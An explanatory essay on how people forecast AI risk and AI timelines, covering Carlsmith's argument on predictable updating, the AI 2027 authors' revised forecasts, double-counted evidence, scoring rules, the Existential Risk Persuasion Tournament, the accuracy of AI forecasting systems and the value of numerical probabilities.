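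### Predictable updating

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who become much more worried each time a better AI model comes out, even though they expected better models. Carlsmith doesn't object to knowing the direction of an update in advance, since only the average expected change has to be zero. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you can be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. It would rise by one percentage point, which is balanced by the 1% chance that it falls to zero.

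His main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose you think GPT-6 is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and you would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and feels abstract, so you say 10%. When the model arrives and is as clever as you expected, you jump to 50%. You have learned almost nothing you didn't already expect, so most of that jump should have happened earlier.

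Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He originally gave a 5% probability to doom and 65% to the arrival of the relevant AI systems, which implied only about an 8% chance of doom once such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, so he raised his overall probability of doom.

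Conservation of expected evidence also limits how often large increases can happen. The chance a person assigns to their credence ever growing x-fold should be at most 1/x. Someone at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%, because a higher chance would make their expected future credence more than 1%. A skeptic can test their credence by asking how much a paper in *Nature* or a frightening demonstration would raise it, and how likely they are to see one.

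Some people with a low p(doom) should still expect to grow more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign a mile downstream. Most likely they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive and probably go well is in a similar position, but this justifies only a small rise, such as from 8% to 10%, and not a rise to 50%.

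Christiano admits that his answers vary from day to day without new information, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worked out a similar case, in which a credence swings between 20% and 30%. It can have at most a 2/3 chance of rising from 20% to 30% and at most a 7/8 chance of falling back, so the chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent. A person who expects their number to keep swinging is therefore reporting moods as well as evidence. Grace suggests that people can hold only some of the considerations in mind at once, and that different ones come to mind on different days.

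Carlsmith warns against using any of this to defend an old number. If someone said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is more reasonable, the old number may simply have been wrong, and he recommends saying "oops".

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have the fullest public record of revised forecasts. In April 2025 they and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by January 2026 he had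 moved it to the end of 2030 because progress had been slower than in the scenario. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 over the same nine months, partly because of corrections to the group's timeline model, which outside critics had examined in detail.

Several newspapers reported this as the collapse of a confident prediction. Some compared the year the forecasters had once thought most likely with their new median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. The most likely year and the median can be years apart even in a single forecast, so the comparison exaggerated the change.

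In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a software engineering test was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, though a reader objected that some were too vague to grade, such as the claim that companies would update models "frequently".

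The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%. They deserve credit for choosing the less flattering figure, but they were still grading their own predictions. A later note raised the estimate to about 75% as of July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%.

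Their forecasts had already reversed direction by then. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that an AI company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. One reason for the change was that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 thus affected the forecast twice, through METR's measurements and through his impression of it. Counting it twice is legitimate only to the extent that his impression captured something the measurements missed.

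The largest revision came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

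One of their methods applies Bayes' rule directly. They discarded the simulated futures from their existing model that didn't match METR's estimate, and the median arrival date in the rest was February 2027. The weakness is that the remaining futures are a small fraction of those simulated by a model that had just made a poor prediction. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

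### Patel and Christiano in 2026

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. His reasons include METR's estimate and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures on how much research their models do. He gives particular weight to mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

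On September 9, two months before METR's report, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He cited the recent growth in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He thought AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and that the automated researchers could then improve their successors.

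The statement contained no probability, but he gave several in November. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his figure for takeover. The 20% from his lecture covered a broader set of harms. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if there were no slowdown.

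It is hard to say how much his estimate has changed, because the size of an update can be calculated only if a person answers the same question twice. In 2023 he put the probability of takeover at 22% with no deadline, and a 10% chance within one year could be part of that total. In September he made clear that he is more worried about the near future.

### Disputed ratios and repeated evidence

People have to judge the likelihood ratio themselves, because Bayes' rule doesn't supply it. Patel thinks AI's success in mathematics would be much more probable if automated AI research were close than if it were distant, because AI companies mainly need solutions to well-defined problems and care little about new theory. But Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Someone who thinks AI research depends on those abilities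 would choose a ratio closer to 1.

Informed people can therefore follow the same news and still disagree widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Their odds differ at least fourfold, and we can't tell from the two numbers how much of the gap comes from different starting points and how much from different likelihood ratios.

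Another problem is that people count the same evidence more than once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of November's revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and introduced them as responses to METR's report. Some had other grounds too, since Patel also relied on mathematics and Christiano was already alarmed in September. But a reader who treats each revision as independent evidence will count METR's estimate several times. That estimate was also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

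The error from counting shared evidence more than once grows quickly. Suppose ten people tell you that they have become more worried, and all ten are relying on one report with a likelihood ratio of 2. If you started at even odds, you should now be at 2 to 1, or 67%. If you treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence, you will end up at 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. Starting from 10%, you would end up above 99% instead of at 18%. The correct answer is often somewhere in between. If each person had also found independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, even odds should become about 5 to 1.

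Deference, which means adopting someone's credence because of who holds it, makes the repetition harder to see. Lifland reports that in mid-2024 his median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. That can be sensible, since they may have known things he didn't. But if one of them later took his 2035 as independent support, they would be counting their own opinion as evidence.

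The usual remedy is to keep two numbers, one for your impression based on the arguments and evidence you have assessed yourself, and one for the view you reach after taking other people's opinions into account. Suppose Ann studies a report and arrives at 40%. Ben, whose own impression is 10%, trusts Ann and moves to 25%. If Ben announces only the 25%, Carol will think two people have found reasons for concern. If he gives both numbers, she can see that his worry comes from Ann. Ben should still use the 25% when he makes decisions, because it includes everything he knows.

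A footnote in *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the forecaster usually states probabilities close to the view held before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". Deference makes the forecaster's distribution a bit wider and the median later. The footnote also acknowledges that the views before and after deference are hard to separate, because the forecaster's own views grew out of conversations with many people. Almost everyone in a small field has read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, so even ten sincere first impressions will share some evidence.

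## How calibration is checked, and what cannot be scored

Forecasters who have all read the same essays can't confirm one another's probabilities, but their forecasts can be checked against events. Researchers do this with a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The choice of formula matters most for rare events. If an event leaves no survivors, nobody can score the forecast.

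### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on a wet day and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on a dry one. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 0.36 on the wet day and 1.20 on the dry one. Lower is better on both scales, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

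Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some simpler rules are not. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance, and who states the probability p, would expect a penalty of 0.05(1 − p) + 0.95p, or 0.05 + 0.9p. This is lowest when p is zero, so they would do best by saying 0%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.0475 + (p − 0.05)². The first term is unavoidable because the event is uncertain. The second is the extra penalty for stating any probability other than 5%.

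If q is the true rate, the excess penalty under the logarithmic score is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For a true rate of 5%, the two rules give these excess penalties:

| Forecast | Excess Brier penalty | Excess logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.017 |

If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecast of 1% scores better on average than a forecast of 10% under the Brier score, but worse under the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty depends on the distance in percentage points, and 1% is four points from the true rate while 10% is five. The logarithmic penalty depends mostly on the ratio, and 1% is too low by a factor of five while 10% is too high by a factor of two. A forecast of 0% does as well on average as 10% under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score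 it receives an infinite penalty if the event happens even once.

The two rules can therefore rank forecasters differently. Suppose two people forecast a hundred separate events, and one always says 1% while the other always says 10%. The 1% forecaster scores better under both rules if three or fewer events happen, and the 10% forecaster does if six or more happen. If four or five happen, the 1% forecaster has the better Brier score but the worse logarithmic score. Five is the most likely number if the true rate is 5%.

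The ratio of the estimated probability to the true one usually matters most in decisions about disasters. A government that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 5% will value a preventive measure at a fifth of its worth, and one that estimates 10% will value it at double. The logarithmic score is better at detecting such errors, but one or two surprises can dominate the average.

### Calibration and discrimination

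A good score takes more than calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and Dana forecasts 30% every day. Dana is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Dana's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Luis can tell the half of days with a 60% chance of rain from the half with no chance, but he exaggerates the risk and forecasts 80% and 20%. He is badly calibrated, yet he scores 0.16. If he forecast 60% and 0% instead, he would score 0.12.

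Statisticians split the Brier score to measure discrimination and calibration separately. Anyone who always stated the average would score 0.21. Luis's discrimination, his ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, lowers his score from there by 0.09, and his miscalibration raises it by 0.04. He could fix the miscalibration by checking his record and adjusting his numbers. Dana's problem is harder to fix, because she would have to learn about the weather.

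Checking calibration at small probabilities takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred independent events and is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the right probability was 0.1%, that chance is about 90%, so seeing none of the events happen is weak evidence about which probability was right.

### Why p(doom) resists scoring

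If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. Such forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the lower probability always scores better.

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by some date a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If the date passes safely, that favors the second forecaster only slightly. The first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and an observer who began at even odds between them should now give the first 48%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 24 comparable events that all failed to happen, since 0.91 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 0.1. The events would have to be independent, and the two forecasters would have to disagree as widely about each. The first arrival of superintelligence can't provide such a series because it happens only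 once.

Many people give a p(doom) with no deadline, so humanity's survival can't count against it. Forecasts of smaller disasters, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity, are easier to score because people would still be alive to check them. But a forecaster could be right about a disaster of that size and wrong about extinction, which may depend on whether anyone can stop an AI system that has already done great harm.

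Researchers can instead ask the same people to forecast both extinction risk and events in the next few years. If those who do well on the near-term questions tend to give similar estimates of extinction risk, that is some reason to trust those estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, participants spent four months in a four-stage discussion process, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved others' forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

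The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, but on AI they still disagreed widely at the end. In its 2023 report, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, almost eight times as high. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%.

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the results concerned AI performance: three tests for language models (MATH, on competition mathematics; MMLU, on exam questions from many subjects; QuALITY, on understanding long texts) and the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

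| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability on all four questions, with likelihood ratios in their favor from 2.2 to 3.7. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to forecast poorly on every question. The combined evidence is therefore stronger than a single ratio of about 3, but much weaker than the ratio of about 65 that comes from multiplying all four as if they were independent.

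Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to sell for $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen, so their better record on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that their own field will move quickly.

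Caution helped the superforecasters elsewhere, but it took no special skill. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

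The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so this record gives little reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% over the other.

It is reasonable to give the AI questions more weight than the hydrogen ones when judging a forecast about AI, but a p(doom) depends both on whether powerful AI arrives and on how dangerous it is. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4% by giving superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it did. If recent progress now makes its arrival look certain, the estimate should rise to 2%. To reach the experts' 3%, the superforecaster would also have to change their mind about the danger, and an AI's score on a mathematics test is little evidence about that.

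The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Who underestimated AI progress

The tournament's forecasts on AI date from before most people had used a chatbot, and forecasters might have learned from the surprise. Benjamin Todd (2026), co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, examined predictions about the following years in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that most forecasters still expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected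 in six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability. AI reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

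Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

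Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underrated early gains on a test because they were small in percentage points, though a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts from the same period were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey about test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI beat the median by 20 percentage points. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do, but not everything connected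 with AI. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The widest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium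 problem.

A median date is hard to grade exactly because someone whose median is 2054 could still give 2026 a fair chance. Other forecasters gave probabilities for dates much closer to the event. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year. This miss alone would prove little, but it is more troubling because it is the latest in a series of misses in the same direction.

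Company leaders therefore have the best record on speed in Todd's comparison, followed by AI experts. Some of the leaders also give high probabilities of catastrophe, such as Amodei's 25%, but their record on speed supports only the part of their worry that depends on AI arriving soon. Knowing what their own laboratories are about to release helps them forecast the next six months, but it gives them no comparable advantage in predicting whether a superintelligent system would turn on people. Most of them also made their predictions without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

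The researchers' mistake about 2054 is a reason to trust their risk estimates less, though it doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, which would suggest the risk is higher than they estimated. But they misjudged the technology's timing by decades, so they may have misjudged its dangers in either direction.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

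AI models now make forecasts, and they can answer thousands of questions where a person might answer fifty. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. It converts Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and being certain and right every time gives 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for ordinary language models. Even 68.9 is well short of perfect, since a forecaster would get the same score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

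In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would often differ at least this much by chance, but this doesn't prove that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The superforecasters also answered their questions in 2024, and the institute warns that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time.

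Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point about the old baseline in its caveats. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems are copying prices from prediction platforms. Half of the ForecastBench questions come from these platforms, and forecasters see the platform's price, which is already a good forecast.

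*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters add to that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Submitting the price unchanged would score about 70.9 on these questions. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both probably added something. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Forecasters have no such price to rely on for extinction, because traders couldn't collect their winnings.

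The forecasting site Metaculus has run a stricter test. It hides the forecasts of its ten professional forecasters from the AI systems, and both sides answer the same questions at the same time. On its head-to-head scale, where zero is a tie, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, with only four professionals beating every bot.

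Rankings in open contests can exaggerate a forecaster's skill. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a bot running an ordinary Claude model came 33rd out of 1,130, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Specialized systems did better. One from the company Preseen came third in that contest, and in August bots held five of the top ten places in the next one. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

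### Whether the skill carries over to unusual questions

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI forecasters match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He asks how quickly their performance declines as the questions become less ordinary. Most estimates of AI risk, including AIRO's, address questions that are unusual in several ways.

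One kind Alexander discusses is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at these, and Alexander reports that the experts he consulted expect gradual improvement. Causal questions, such as whether the victory would itself cause a crash, are harder still, because a bad economy might cause both. Researchers can't rerun history to check the answer, so the institute is testing AI models on a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The question of how much a safety law would reduce the risk of catastrophe is also causal.

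AI progress is another weak spot, as the 5% for a Millennium problem showed, although some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem. Part of the explanation may be forecasters' habit of favoring the status quo, which usually works. Metaculus reminds its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for questions that resolve within months, as the no-change algorithm's success in the 2022 tournament shows. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that expecting slow change may mislead people over longer periods, and that they get few chances to find out because a forecast for 2050 takes decades to check.

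For distant questions, we can mostly only compare forecasters with one another. In July, Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have reasoned from the same published research, and nobody will know for 14 years whether they were right.

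Alexander then asked the systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he set the figures aside because he thought the question was probably not one that AI forecasters are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's failure to trust the machines. He argued that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. But a treaty depends on diplomacy as well as technology, and superforecasters made their reputation on questions like whether two governments will sign an agreement. If no treaty is signed, that will be weak evidence about who was right, since it would lower the odds favoring a 10% forecast over the 2.2% forecast by only about 8%.

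## Whether numerical precision improves judgment

Alexander's AI forecasters gave the treaty a 1% or 2.2% chance, which most people would have just called very unlikely. Researchers have tested whether numbers improve on such phrases, mostly using questions about world affairs that resolved within months. Numbers are clearer to readers and, when good forecasters use them, more accurate than broad categories. But people without training can become overconfident when they have to give numbers.

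### What readers take words to mean

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs agreed that the chance of success was about 30%, but they wrote to Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy understood it as favorable odds (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). Kennedy might still have gone ahead if the Chiefs had told him 30%, but he would have known what they thought.

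Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, and his colleagues agreed to write that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them afterwards what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed giving a few phrases fixed meanings, with "probable" meaning about 75%, give or take 12 points. American intelligence agencies now have a similar official scale, on which "even chance" covers 45% to 55%.

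Such scales help only if readers know the definitions. A review cited in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that people usually take "almost certain" to mean 86% and "very likely" to mean 85%, although official scales treat them as different. People usually take "unlikely" to mean 16%, but on a seven-step scale that the National Intelligence Council has used, it covers roughly 29% to 42%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that readers understood word lists built from evidence about the terms' meanings better than the official ones.

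Even a good list of probability words would be too coarse for p(doom). On the seven-step scale, everything from 0% to 14% is "remote". That word would cover both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction from AI, so a reader wouldn't learn that the two groups disagreed. This argument for numbers doesn't depend on how accurate either group is, so it applies to events decades away as well as to next month's election.

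Numbers can also help people find the reasons for a disagreement. In spring 2011 the CIA told President Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for something more definite, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60% and another official said 95%. Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials had become confident in their ability to find targets, while he was thinking of the agency's mistaken judgments about Iraq's weapons. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an early draft of the 2018 paper. They add that Obama, whose advisers' estimates ran from 35% to 95%, wondered whether the numbers "disguised uncertainty".

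Knowing the size of a disagreement doesn't guarantee progress on it. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments as well as numbers, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much.

### Rounding off 888,328 forecasts

Replacing a number with a vague word loses no information if the finer distinctions that forecasters make are only noise. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. In a 2018 paper, Friedman and colleagues tried to answer this with data from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data cover 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people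 made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. Two bins correspond to verbs such as "we judge", which indicate only that something is probably true. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and any forecast above 67% becomes 83%. Seven bins correspond to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Because many of the forecasts were repeated updates by the same person on the same event, the researchers averaged within each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample.

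The table gives the mean increase in error after rounding, with the median in parentheses. The last column uses the official 2015 scale, which has seven unequal bins and makes finer distinctions near 0% and 100%.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Official 2015 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
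| Trained, working in teams | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Everyone | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |

Most people's forecasts become noticeably less accurate only when they are rounded into very crude categories. Replacing their numbers with seven well-defined phrases increases their error by a percent or two at most. The percentage increase is much larger for superforecasters, partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. A forecaster who gives 2% to something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% makes the score about twelve times worse, but 7% is still a good forecast.

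Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person needed before rounding stopped doing detectable harm. The average superforecaster needed about 11, each about nine percentage points wide. According to one of their statistical models, an ordinary forecaster of average skill needed fewer than four. These estimates are conservative, because small losses are hard to detect in one person's record, but they give no reason to care about the difference between 22% and 23%, so Christiano was right to warn readers against taking the second digit of his 22% seriously. The forecasters also seem to have seen little use in such fine distinctions, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

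The accuracy lost by rounding also depended on how probable the event seemed. Rounding to seven bins made superforecasters' scores only about 2% worse near even odds. In the lowest bin, where most estimates of extinction risk fall, it made them 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes Friedman as saying that precision is most useful at very small probabilities, and that forecasters can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance.

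The published figures support numerical precision mainly for superforecasters. For all forecasters together, rounding the lowest estimates to 7% raised the error by 3.4% on average but slightly reduced it at the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved these estimates by 7.5% at the median, probably because forecasters were overconfident. If someone says 1% about events that happen 5% of the time, changing every 1% to 7% brings the forecasts closer to the truth. A very small number from a person without a track record may therefore contain less information than the word "remote".

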